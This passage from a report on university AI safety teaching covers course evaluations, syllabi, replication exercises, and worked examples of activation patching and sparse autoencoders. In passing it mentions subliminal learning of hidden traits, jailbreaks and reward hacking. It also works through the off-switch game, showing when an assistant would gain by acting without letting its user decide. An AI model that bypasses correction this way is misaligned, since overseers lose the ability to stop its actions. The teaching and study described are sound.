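The workload was moderate, averaging about five and a half hours a week outside class. Of the 32 students who rated the course's difficulty, ten found it easy or very easy and five found it difficult. One student summed up the course as "Fake, but in an interesting way," and several wanted more technical lectures or problem sets.

The main weakness was feedback, which nine of 32 students rated fair or unsatisfactory, though others found the comments specific and helpful. Students also complained that the staff announced project details and grading criteria late. The final projects started in early November, which left about a month to finish them. Information was scattered across Slack, a reading platform, online forms and a separate website. Rinberg accepted most of these criticisms, and his recommendations include starting the projects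 earlier and sharing the grading criteria from the beginning.

Fourteen students ticked "concentration or department requirement" as a reason for enrolling, and 22 ticked "elective" (they could tick both). The 14 probably meant that the course counted towards a requirement they could also have met with other courses.

The staff sent the 69 students a second anonymous questionnaire and got 21 replies. Rinberg had ChatGPT summarise the replies and edited the result very lightly, so his account gives themes but not how many students raised each one. The themes closely match the official evaluation, but many of the same students may have answered both, so the match adds only limited support.

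In the official evaluation, 32 students also answered a question about whether the course had affected their plans for further study or work. Nine chose "very much so" and nine "quite a bit", together 56% of those who answered. Eight chose "moderately", five "somewhat" and one "not at all".

The share for the whole class could be anywhere from 28% (18 of 65), if none of the 33 students who didn't respond would have said the same, to 78%, if all of them would have. Either extreme is unlikely, but students who got a lot out of a course may well be more willing to fill in a form about it, so 56% is more likely to be too high than too low.

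Students also weren't asked in what direction their plans had changed. In the comments, one student wrote that the course had strengthened an existing wish to work in AI safety, and another had discovered a new research direction. A third valued the introduction but did not intend to change research interests entirely. In the staff's own questionnaire, some students said the course had confirmed interests they already had. One former enthusiast for mechanistic interpretability came away thinking there were other routes to safety. A count of people entering the field would not include that last change, which may matter a good deal for what the student does next.

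Harvard's staff scored Homework Zero, so in a few years they could compare the careers of applicants who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly missed out. The comparison would be imperfect, because the staff also weighed interest and background, and it would cover few people. It would still reveal more about careers than asking the admitted students how they felt in December.

The sharpest criticism was that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel." The student who wrote this wanted more time to challenge the guest speakers and thought that putting nearly every session on YouTube discouraged controversy. Almost identical passages appear under several questions in the evaluation, so much of the criticism may come from one person. But others also wanted more debate. Rinberg reports that those who answered the second questionnaire had a "reasonably strong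 desire" to question speakers and contested claims.

However, 27 of 29 students agreed that they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics in class. Students may feel free to speak and still find that a lecture leaves them little time to do so.

Barak taught the course again in autumn 2026. His posted lecture notes from the second class (Barak, 2026) include introductions by second-year undergraduates and students taking a joint master's and MBA.

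Rinberg doubted that the first course, in 2025, would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn, cared little about grades and could cope with vague instructions. The younger students in the 2026 course make it a useful test of that doubt. Some undergraduates had taken the first course, however, and one final-year student told future classes that a little Python was enough preparation. The younger students in 2026 also varied in experience. One student's introduction said "I think AI is cool," while a second-year was already doing AI safety research.

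### Shibaura: safety without coding

Tan and colleagues designed their Shibaura course for students with mixed backgrounds, including exchange undergraduates. The 35 students met for three and a half hours on seven Wednesday mornings and worked in seven groups. They began with the basics of machine learning, moved on to generative models and spent the later weeks mostly on alignment.

Shibaura's course had no programming labs. For the final project, each group picked a topic, worked out who might be harmed and how, proposed a way to test for the risk and argued for a way to reduce it. The group then gave a presentation and handed in a report of at least two pages. Students had to plan an experiment but not get it to run, as Harvard's students did. Planning requires less equipment and preparation, but students who never run the test won't find out whether it works.

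Nineteen students, or 54%, answered a voluntary questionnaire at the end. The results below are numbers of students, calculated from the published percentages, and 5 is the best score.

| Question | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned machine-learning fundamentals | 13 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Learned the range of applications | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Learned to reason about ethics and safety | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
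| Satisfaction | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Own engagement | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On each of the three learning questions, 16 of the 19 gave one of the top two scores, and 16 were satisfied with the course overall. Tan and colleagues note that students' confidence in reasoning about safety kept pace with their knowledge of machine learning, even without coding. They suggest that mixing technical lectures with group analysis helped.

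A simpler explanation is that some students may have answered all three learning questions with their general opinion of the course, since the three questions have exactly the same number of high, neutral and bottom scores. If so, the answers are closer to one measurement of satisfaction than to three measurements of learning.

The scores also cannot show a gain, because nobody tested the students at the start. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that satisfied students may be more likely to answer a voluntary survey. They plan to add checks before and after the course and to grade the final reports against a set rubric. The checks would show whether students knew more after seven weeks. To find out whether the course design caused any gain, the university would also need a comparison, such as a parallel class with coding labs, because students who use chatbots every day may pick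 up some of the material anyway.

The criticisms may be more useful than the scores. Some Shibaura students wanted coding or short demonstrations, and some wanted fewer guest lectures and more discussion. Harvard's students also asked for more technical work and more discussion, although their course was already much more technical. For the next version, Tan and colleagues considered five- to eight-minute demonstrations in which the instructor would show students a model failing. They also considered a short introduction for students new to machine learning, some of whom had struggled in the first weeks.

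One of the seven groups later turned its project into a peer-reviewed paper for a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. So a project from a class without programming can grow into a publication. It is unclear how much the class contributed, since the students may have arrived with research experience and they kept working after the course. Tan and colleagues call the result anecdotal.

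### A course for philosophers, and how it might go wrong

*I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes a 2023 course with a 15-week reading list that combines philosophy, AI safety and the social study of science and technology. The teacher couldn't count on students knowing much philosophy, let alone AI. The first three weeks cover how AI works. Students then read about extinction risk, whether a machine's intelligence is related to its goals, machine consciousness and what people owe to future generations. Technical alignment doesn't get its own week until week 14, and governance follows in week 15. The teacher hoped that some students would consider a career in AI safety, and planned to recommend an online course to them near the end.

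One reader objected that nearly all the required reading came from the circles around LessWrong and effective altruism. He argued that students need to know which claims almost everybody accepts and which would strike other professors as crazy. Another reader suggested adding critics such as Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses the fear of extinction. A third wasn't sure how much time a course should spend on arguments that the teacher considers bad.

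The first objection is somewhat overstated, since the list includes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the science-and-technology scholar Sheila Jasanoff and a standard taxonomy of harms from language models. But the list does lack a week on the case against worrying about AI catastrophe. Harvard's dissatisfied student made much the same complaint about a different set of authorities, the companies. In a young subject, most people who have written enough to fill a syllabus already think the subject is important, so a teacher has to make an extra effort to find good opponents.

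Before teaching the course for the fourth time, the same teacher published a list of ways such teaching can go wrong. Students may conclude that the problem is hopeless because it looks too hard and time seems too short. The teacher's remedy is to spend time on current alignment and governance work and on how students could join in. The teacher also planned to include the debate over pausing AI development in the updated syllabus.

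Other students may be baffled by talk of machines that suddenly threaten humanity. The teacher recommends starting these students with the history of AI and the rival schools of thought that led to today's language models. Technically minded students may be too excited about building things to take the risks seriously, and may respond better to examples and industry vocabulary. Some students will treat the course as just another grade.

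The teacher also expects some students to say that AI ethics matters more than alignment, and proposes to answer that present-day ethical problems are themselves a form of misalignment. This may calm the argument, but it doesn't answer a student who thinks universities should worry about biased hiring software before extinction, because calling both problems misalignment doesn't show which should come first.

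The teacher said these things had mostly not happened in the course, so the list is a set of informed worries and gives little evidence of how often students despair. In Harvard's evaluation, one student reported learning "not to fear the rapid growth of AI". Another took some risks of misalignment more seriously, but still expected the near-term harms to be familiar ones such as scams and job losses. None of the published comments sounds hopeless, but Harvard's students had chosen the subject and could imagine working on it. A philosophy class open to the whole university is more likely to include students who hear about the danger and see nothing they could do about it.

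### Replication as coursework and as research

Running the Harvard course led Rinberg to see a role for universities in testing how robust AI safety results are. Many papers in the field, he writes, amount to "we tried a thing and it worked". He thinks such papers can be valuable, and that academics are well placed to find out when the results break down and which conditions the papers leave out.

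Someone has to check a method, and a professor with no stake in it is a better judge than the company that developed it. Harvard's budgets suggest that at least some of this work is affordable. People who try to reproduce a result also often find that the original paper left out important details, as Hughes (2026) points out in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*.

The main difficulty is that academic careers reward new findings, so a young researcher who spends years checking other people's may struggle to get a job. Some results also depend on models or internal data that companies don't share. And if checking were all that universities did, companies would decide which ideas were worth checking. Rinberg, though, calls checking only "one place for academia".

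The students' replications provide little evidence for his view so far. All the Homework Zero applicants attempted the same task with code from the course staff. If most succeeded, that would show that the procedure works as supplied, which is useful but far from an independent test. The staff also needed assignments that students could finish, so they had good reason to avoid papers with fragile results. And when a student fails to reproduce a figure, the mistake may be in the paper or in the student's work.

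The midterm came closer to what Rinberg has in mind, because changing the model or dataset tests whether a result holds beyond its original setting. Some final projects went further. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), a collection of the students' work, includes a study of "subliminal learning", in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's hidden traits. For example, it can pick up a liking for owls from lists of numbers. The four students investigated how this happens, which is a harder question than whether it happens.

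Rinberg's account has no tally of how many replications succeeded, failed or held only under certain conditions. The course could produce one fairly easily. With five papers to choose from and groups of two to four students, each paper would have had between three and seven groups on average. If the staff asked each group working on the same paper to vary something different, agreed in advance what would count as success, and published the failures too, the midterm would become a small robustness study.

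AI tools may change this kind of coursework before many universities have adopted it. Rinberg required a twist partly so that students couldn't just point a coding agent at a paper's existing code, and he suspected that AI might eventually make the twist too easy as well. Less than a year later, Hughes described Faraday, an AI agent trained to replicate papers. It has 27 billion parameters, which is small for a frontier model, but it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it hadn't been trained on.

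Those tasks weren't Harvard's assignments, but a reproduced figure is becoming weaker proof of what a student can do. The same development is good for research, because a university could use AI to check far more papers than its students have time for. In 2025, Barak had already encouraged students to use AI as much as they could and told them to expect more ambitious projects as a result. Teachers who follow him will probably have to give more weight to the meetings and poster sessions, where students must explain in person why a result held up or didn't.

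## How interpretability is taught: two research traditions and two common exercises

In spring 2026, a new interpretability course at Stanford based three-quarters of the grade on reproducing a figure from a published paper, an exercise much like Harvard's midterm assignment. The papers that interpretability students read and reproduce come from two research traditions. University researchers built one by explaining image classifiers and analysing language models. Researchers at AI companies began the other, mechanistic interpretability, which spread through web publications, forums and bootcamps. The two groups had little contact until about 2023, but several courses now teach both traditions.

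### How the traditions formed

In the 2010s, academics who wanted to explain an image classifier mostly made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence its output. Those who studied language models often used probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. If a probe can predict from those numbers whether a word is a noun, the information is present in the model, though the model may never use it.

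In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused studies of this kind to about 2016. In 2018 academics held BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the subject, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. By 2020 the ACL's main conference had a separate track for interpretability.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of web articles that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to distrust. Members of the group later moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned from image models to language models. They compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

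Olah's approach was new in image research, but in language research, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it continued what academics were already doing. Some of the newcomers to language research were also new to machine learning, and many hoped that understanding AI systems would reduce the risk of human extinction. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, so many academics didn't know the community existed.

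### Rediscovery, and the pull of a label

When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, academics complained that they were rediscovering known methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one prominent paper left out about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas, another language researcher, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

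Teaching materials contributed to the problem. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists on language models with papers from 2021 or 2022. One such guide, by Neel Nanda, explained activation patching correctly but credited it to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Their work on "induction heads" supports this. If a text contains "ABABA", one part of the model finds an earlier A and another attends to whatever followed it, which helps the model predict B. Academics had already described what single components did, but this research explained how two of them worked together. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that it went further than earlier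 studies. Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers still neglected the specialised language venues.

Many academics nevertheless adopted the newcomers' label. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why with some irony: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The pizza refers to student societies that discuss AI risk over meals. Both had published in the older tradition, so this is one side's history, though they also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

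By 2024, "mechanistic" had at least four meanings. Strictly, it covered only research that identifies causes inside a model, but people also applied it to any study of a model's internals, to anything the newer community produced, or to interpretability in general. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a strict definition, under which an explanation must be causal and falsifiable, among other things. Teachers have used the term more loosely. One of the first classes in Stanford's course "Mechanistic Interpretability" (2026) covers input attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps, although Olah coined the term to exclude those methods.

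Stanford's guest speakers in 2026 included both Nanda and Saphra, and its slides trace activation patching to the 2020 research and to statistical work from 1992 and 2001. David Bau's students at Northeastern University in Boston start with a 2020 blog post and an academic primer, both required reading in *Week 1*. Another Northeastern course, *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), begins mostly with mechanistic methods and then turns to what people can do with an explanation.

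Universities still teach separate courses on explainability. *Interpretable and Explainable AI* (2026) opens with a 2017 paper on making the field more rigorous and with a guest lecture on networks that are interpretable by design.

### Exercise one: activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular part of a model helps to produce a particular answer. The student runs the model on two similar prompts, copies one internal activation from one run into the other, and sees how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use prompts about two landmarks:

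1. Run the "clean" prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run the "corrupted" prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

The student measures the effect by comparing logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next word before converting them into probabilities. The logit difference is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The values below are invented.

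| Run | Logit difference | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.0 | Paris is about 20 times as likely as Rome |
| Corrupted | −1.0 | Rome is about 2.7 times as likely as Paris |
| Patched | 2.0 | Paris is about 7.4 times as likely as Rome |

The corrupted and clean runs give the two ends of a scale, and the student works out how far along it the patch moved the model:

*share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75*

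A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can also fall outside that range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. For example, a patched value of 4.0 would score 1.25. The student then repeats the procedure for other activations and plots the scores as a heat map. Researchers use the same formula, as in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which applies it to models that count the letters in a word.

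The 0.75 is causal evidence because the student changed one thing and the answer changed. For this pair of prompts, the copied activation was enough to restore three-quarters of the difference. A component late in the network receives the results of everything before it, so several components in a chain could each score 0.75, and the score doesn't measure a component's share of the computation.

The score also does not show that the model needs the component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two components that can each produce the answer alone. Copying in either clean activation restores the answer, but damaging just one does no harm because the other still works. If the model needs both components, copying in one clean activation does not restore the answer, and damaging either one breaks it. Students therefore need to test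 both restoring and damaging components.

Even then, patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both landmark prompts call for a place name, so any component that only encodes "the answer is a place" will score close to zero, however important it is.

A patch can also raise its score by damaging the model. Suppose it disrupts the model so badly that Paris and Rome become equally likely. The logit difference is then 0, and the formula gives (0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25, although the model has recovered no knowledge about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the model's score for each answer separately.

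The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the results. Earlier researchers added random noise to the words' internal representations and found that a model's factual knowledge seemed to be concentrated in certain middle layers. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the landmark with another one, the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. In these tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping words did. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping words gave the more concentrated effects. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the earlier result was wrong, but a student who tried only one method would be too confident in it.

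Northeastern University's *Week 5* shows how hard it is to fit these cautions into a lesson. It explains patching clearly, using France and Germany instead of the landmarks, and distinguishes changing behaviour from showing that a component is necessary. But it also teaches, based on the noise experiments, that models store facts in one type of component and track who has which attribute in another, without mentioning Zhang and Nanda's result. It does direct students to a later week on validating their interpretations.

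The same lesson includes an hour-long exercise in finding where a model processes puns. Students compare "Time flies like an arrow; fruit flies like a banana" with "Time passes like an arrow; fruit falls like a stone". The lesson's advice is to change only the thing being studied, but these sentences differ in three words, so a bright spot on the heat map might reflect the pun or just the change from "banana" to "stone". Students compare 10 to 15 such pairs, which helps only if the pairs don't all share the same flaw.

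### Exercise two: sparse autoencoders

Patching can show which component matters, but that component may do several unrelated things. For instance, a single unit might respond to both legal language and DNA sequences. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units by storing each concept as a pattern across many units.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate those patterns. It turns an activation *x* into a longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from the list. Each entry in the list is a "latent", which ideally stands for one concept. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version, which in slightly simpler notation is:

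*encoder: z = ReLU(Ex + b)*

*decoder: x̂ = Dz + c*

*loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimize the average loss. The first part of the loss is the squared error in rebuilding *x*. The second is a penalty for using latents, and *λ* sets its strength.

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that an activation has only two entries, and the model really uses one for "French" and the other for "law". A French legal document produces *x* = (3, 4). The SAE has three latents, whose decoder patterns are (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for law and (0.6, 0.8) for a mixture. With suitable invented encoder weights, the latents come out as follows:

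- French: 1×3 − 1×4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0
- law: −2×3 + 1×4 = −2, which also becomes 0
- mixture: 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 − 0.2 = 4.8

With *c* set to zero, the decoder multiplies 4.8 by (0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.88, 3.84), close to the original. The squared error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04. If *λ* is 0.1, the penalty is 0.48 and the total loss is 0.52.

The example also shows a flaw in the method. If the SAE had used the separate French and law latents, it would have rebuilt (3, 4) perfectly, but the penalty would have been 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. The mixture therefore has a lower loss, even though the model represents the two concepts separately. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this tendency in real SAEs when two concepts often occur together. SAEs also do the opposite, for example splitting a single "punctuation" concept into latents for commas,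 full stops and question marks.

Some latents also have arbitrary gaps. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a latent for words starting with S that might work on 95% of them and fail on the rest, because other latents activate on those words instead. A student who looked only at the words that activated the latent would miss these failures. The results also depend on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two SAEs with different random starting values find partly different latents, and that the overlap shrinks as the number of latents grows.

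Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data made by mixing 3,200 known features, about 20 at a time, into activations with 100 entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. So an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well without finding most of the features in it.

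They then trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with versions that had some parts fixed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model, while the normal ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. This doesn't prove that trained SAEs find nothing, because in one restricted version each decoder pattern could still turn about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves some room to learn. But the usual tests can't establish that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

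Academics had met a similar problem with probes years before. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that, in badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so researchers began to add control tests. This is the strongest example for the complaint that newcomers rediscover what academics already knew, because newcomers who knew this history might have insisted on random baselines sooner.

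### The software and the assignments

Few students could do either exercise in an afternoon if they had to write all the code themselves. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), an anonymous online guide, TransformerLens gives users access to every activation in a model, and NNsight lets them study very large models on remote computers. Other tools supply trained SAEs, which is useful because Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a powerful chip to train each of theirs. Students can do the patching exercise on an ordinary laptop with GPT-2 small, an open model that researchers have studied heavily.

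ARENA, a bootcamp that puts its exercises online, teaches these tools in a course. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes how one of ARENA's main developers reproduced a paper's core results in a notebook, sometimes over a single intense weekend, and then split the code into exercises that each tested one idea. ARENA's SAE exercises later came out separately as *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders colab*, so that people outside the bootcamp could use them. Heimersheim and Nanda also directed beginners to ARENA in their advice for researchers.

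In early 2026, *New ARENA material* announced eight more sets of exercises, each taking one or two days. They cover topics including probes and "attribution graphs", which map how features inside a model influence one another. ARENA used to tell students to work without AI coding assistants. In the announcement, it leans towards letting students use AI to get through most of the material faster and do only selected exercises by hand. In one new exercise, students have to work out why a given experiment failed.

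University courses use similar materials but assign different work. At Stanford, half the term consists of lectures built around notebooks. For the final project, students usually work in groups of two or three, each with a mentor, to reproduce one key figure (*CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*). Staff check that the figure is there and that another student could follow the explanation. In the Amsterdam project course *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (Carcassi, 2025), groups apply existing libraries for patching and SAEs after a week of lectures and student presentations. The University of Oxford's five-day course *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) included one afternoon lab on patching.

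The Northeastern course required much more of its students (Northeastern University, 2026). Bau's students worked in teams, each with computing students, a doctoral student from another discipline and a mentor from his laboratory. Each team chose a concept from outside computer science and investigated how language models represent it. The class learned a method on Tuesdays, and the teams reported their findings on Thursdays. They were scheduled to run patching experiments in week 5, train a probe in week 6 and complete a draft paper by week 12. The university also invited students to join a study of what they learned, which could eventually provide better evidence than the questionnaires at Harvard and Shibaura.

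Some courses are less practical. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group, planned to spend four weeks on what interpretability is for before covering any methods. The University of Washington gives the subject one lecture in a general deep learning course.

### Did interpretability spread because it is easy to teach?

The exercises make this a reasonable hypothesis. A student can produce a heat map from a small model within an hour, and a teacher can quickly see whether it resembles the published one. A student can also understand a tiny model completely. In a March recording from Bau Lab (2026), a speaker says such models are useful mainly for education, because nobody ever fully understands a real one, and calls understanding a tiny one "extremely satisfying".

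The most direct evidence is a method that ARENA left out of its exercises. According to a footnote in a post about how the exercises are made, the method didn't seem very satisfying for students because it required carefully following an exact procedure and contained few new ideas. There were other reasons, including that few researchers were still working on it. The post calls the method "causal tracing", but the details fit causal scrubbing, a demanding and rigorous way to test a proposed explanation of a circuit. If other course designers also choose methods partly by how satisfying they are for students, students will get more practice at finding patterns than at checking them.

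Ease of teaching helps explain which interpretability methods students learn. It explains less well why interpretability spread more than other parts of alignment, because those can be easy to teach too. In the same week as its patching lab, Oxford ran labs on specification gaming and on RLHF, which trains models towards outputs people prefer. Harvard's applicants reproduced emergent misalignment at home. Ease of teaching can't explain the success of the "mechanistic" label either, because probes are at least as simple as patching and academics were using them years before the label became popular.

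Interpretability is also harder to teach to large classes. Stanford received more than 200 applications for the first run of its course and enlarged the class, but it lacked the staff, mentors and computing power to take everyone.

Company prestige is a serious rival explanation for the surge of interest in interpretability. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the surge on the views of Anthropic's leaders and the funders associated with them. He considers the surge misguided, so he isn't neutral, but other evidence also supports this explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a rush of research on SAEs after Anthropic published promising results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that interpretability could help set limits on a model's errors. At Harvard, Barak scheduled four guest lecturers for the one interpretability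 session, all from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. ARENA took the idea for its new "alignment science" chapter, and the material for three of the chapter's five sets of exercises, from an Anthropic blog.

Funding is harder to separate from ease of teaching as an explanation. Charities linked to effective altruism have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability research, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, and Transformer reports that a tight circle of such donors also funds ARENA and MATS. Good exercises take skilled people a long time to write. If donors helped pay for that time, interpretability is easy to teach partly because of their funding.

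Many people also simply want to know how neural networks work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces research on what networks learn back to the 1980s and shows that SAEs build on decades of earlier work on sparse coding. The academic study of language models was growing quickly before ARENA existed or Anthropic published anything. That growth is good evidence that scientific interest mattered, though it doesn't explain why so many newcomers later chose mechanistic interpretability.

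On this evidence, company prestige and funding probably did more than ease of teaching to make mechanistic interpretability popular, though ease of teaching had more influence on which exercises students met first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes his Google DeepMind team's move away from ambitious reverse engineering, a change that may make the two explanations easier to separate. If other companies follow and universities keep setting the same patching and SAE exercises for years, prestige will look less important, though some of those courses may survive only because nobody has rewritten the notebooks.

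## Syllabi compared with the research priorities of AI companies

Alignment courses teach more than interpretability, but professors disagree about what else to include. In spring 2026, students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst spent most of a term on how a machine can learn goals from people. That autumn, students at the University of Pennsylvania studied voting and game theory, while students at Harvard heard from two economists. Safety teams at AI companies work on some of the same problems, but they also have products to protect and far larger models to study.

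### Seven courses side by side

The comparison uses Grosse's 2024 course at Toronto as its early baseline. The 2025 courses are Princeton University's *AI Safety & Alignment*, Harvard's *AI Safety* and the five-day course at the University of Oxford. The 2026 courses are UMass Amherst's *AI Alignment*, the University of Pennsylvania's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* and the shared graduate course at the Fields Institute.

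The coding in the table is original to this reference and uses only the courses' public pages. "Yes" means the outline gives a topic its own session, week, block or lab. "Part" means the topic comes up within a broader one, as a named subtopic, required reading or class experiment. Optional readings don't count. Toronto's column relies on Grosse's general description, so "Yes" there means only that he names the topic, and a dash is weak evidence that he left it out.

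| Topic | Toronto 2024 | Princeton 2025 | Harvard 2025 | Oxford 2025 | UMass 2026 | Penn 2026 | Fields 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Robustness to attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Evaluations and red teaming | – | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Part |
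| Deception and reward hacking | – | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Oversight | Yes | Yes | – | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theory of agents | Yes | – | – | – | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Social choice | Yes | Part | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Economics | – | Yes | Yes | Part | – | – | – |
| Policy | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| AI that improves AI | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Part |

The label "red teaming" means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Reward hacking is earning a high score in training without doing what the designers wanted. The theory of agents covers mathematical models of goal-directed behaviour, including game theory, and social choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences. The policy label covers companies' content rules as well as law.

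All seven courses teach preference training in some form, and all but Penn's teach interpretability. The clearest difference is that Princeton, Harvard and Oxford cover economics and policy but no theory of agents, while the other four do the reverse. With only seven courses, this split could be chance, and it would be less clear under a looser standard for what counts as covering a topic. Princeton's optional readings, for instance, include a formal model of a machine that has to learn what a person wants, which could count as theory of agents.

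The table also doesn't show how much time each topic gets. UMass gives mechanistic interpretability one 75-minute class, while the Fields Institute gives interpretability two weeks, or about six hours. A topic missing from one course may also be taught in another at the same university. For example, the University of Pennsylvania has a separate course, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026), that lists robustness and interpretability among its topics.

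### Idealised agents

Roughly the first half of Grosse's Toronto course covered idealised models of powerful AI, such as a planner that always finds the best plan. Real systems will differ from these models, but he argued that researchers can make precise statements about how an idealised system would behave, then change the assumptions and see whether the conclusions still hold.

The "off-switch game", which is on Penn's syllabus, works this way. An AI assistant can carry out an action, shut itself down or let its user decide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance the action is worth +6 to the user and a 40% chance it is worth −5. The expected values are:

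- act at once: 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 5 = 1.6
- shut down: 0
- let the user decide: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6

If the user always decides correctly, an assistant that aims only to benefit the user should leave the off switch alone, because the user will block the action when it is bad. If the user decides wrongly a fraction *w* of the time, letting the user decide is worth 3.6 × (1 − *w*) − 2*w*, or 3.6 − 5.6*w*. This falls below 1.6 once *w* passes about 36%, and the assistant would then do better to act without asking. An assistant that is certain the action is good also gains nothing by waiting. The argument for an assistant that accepts correction therefore depends on the assistant being unsure and the user being fairly reliable.

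Grosse warned his students that the idea of a system with its own motives might not fit language models. Conitzer asks in a set of slides, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, whether researchers go back and forth "a bit too easily" between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. To illustrate the worry about superintelligence, Conitzer suggests that asking humans for feedback on a vastly more capable AI's decisions might be like asking a dog that has never been abroad whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. If so, training on human preferences would not be enough for such a system, however well it works for current ones.

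Stanford's *Aligning Superintelligence* starts from that abstract case, covering how to ensure that an AI much smarter than humans acts as its human operator intends, and why anyone should expect it not to. The Fields course covers both concrete and abstract problems, with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) in week 4 and power-seeking and utility theory in week 10.

### Whose preferences?

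Stanford's question assumes one operator with one set of intentions. Penn's course begins with the fact that people disagree. In RLHF, developers commonly fit a score to each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of users then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. For the formula to predict these majorities, A's score must exceed B's by about 0.69, B's must exceed C's by the same amount, and C's must exceed A's by the same amount. No three numbers can meet all three conditions. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

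Penn's students also study Arrow's theorem, which shows that the difficulty is general. When there are at least three options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One way around the problem is a "maximal lottery", which picks answers at random, in proportions chosen so that no single answer can beat the lottery in a majority vote. In the example, it picks each answer a third of the time. Against A, it would lose when it picked B, win when it picked C and tie when it picked A. However, a lottery may be an odd way to answer a question about abortion. Only data can show how often real users' preferences form such cycles.

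Like Penn, Northwestern and MIT teach alignment this way. Students in Northwestern's *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment* read recent papers that apply social choice to RLHF. MIT's *AI Alignment* combines political theory with computer science and covers the more basic question of how well technical methods can capture what people think after careful thought.

### Practical safety and its effects on society

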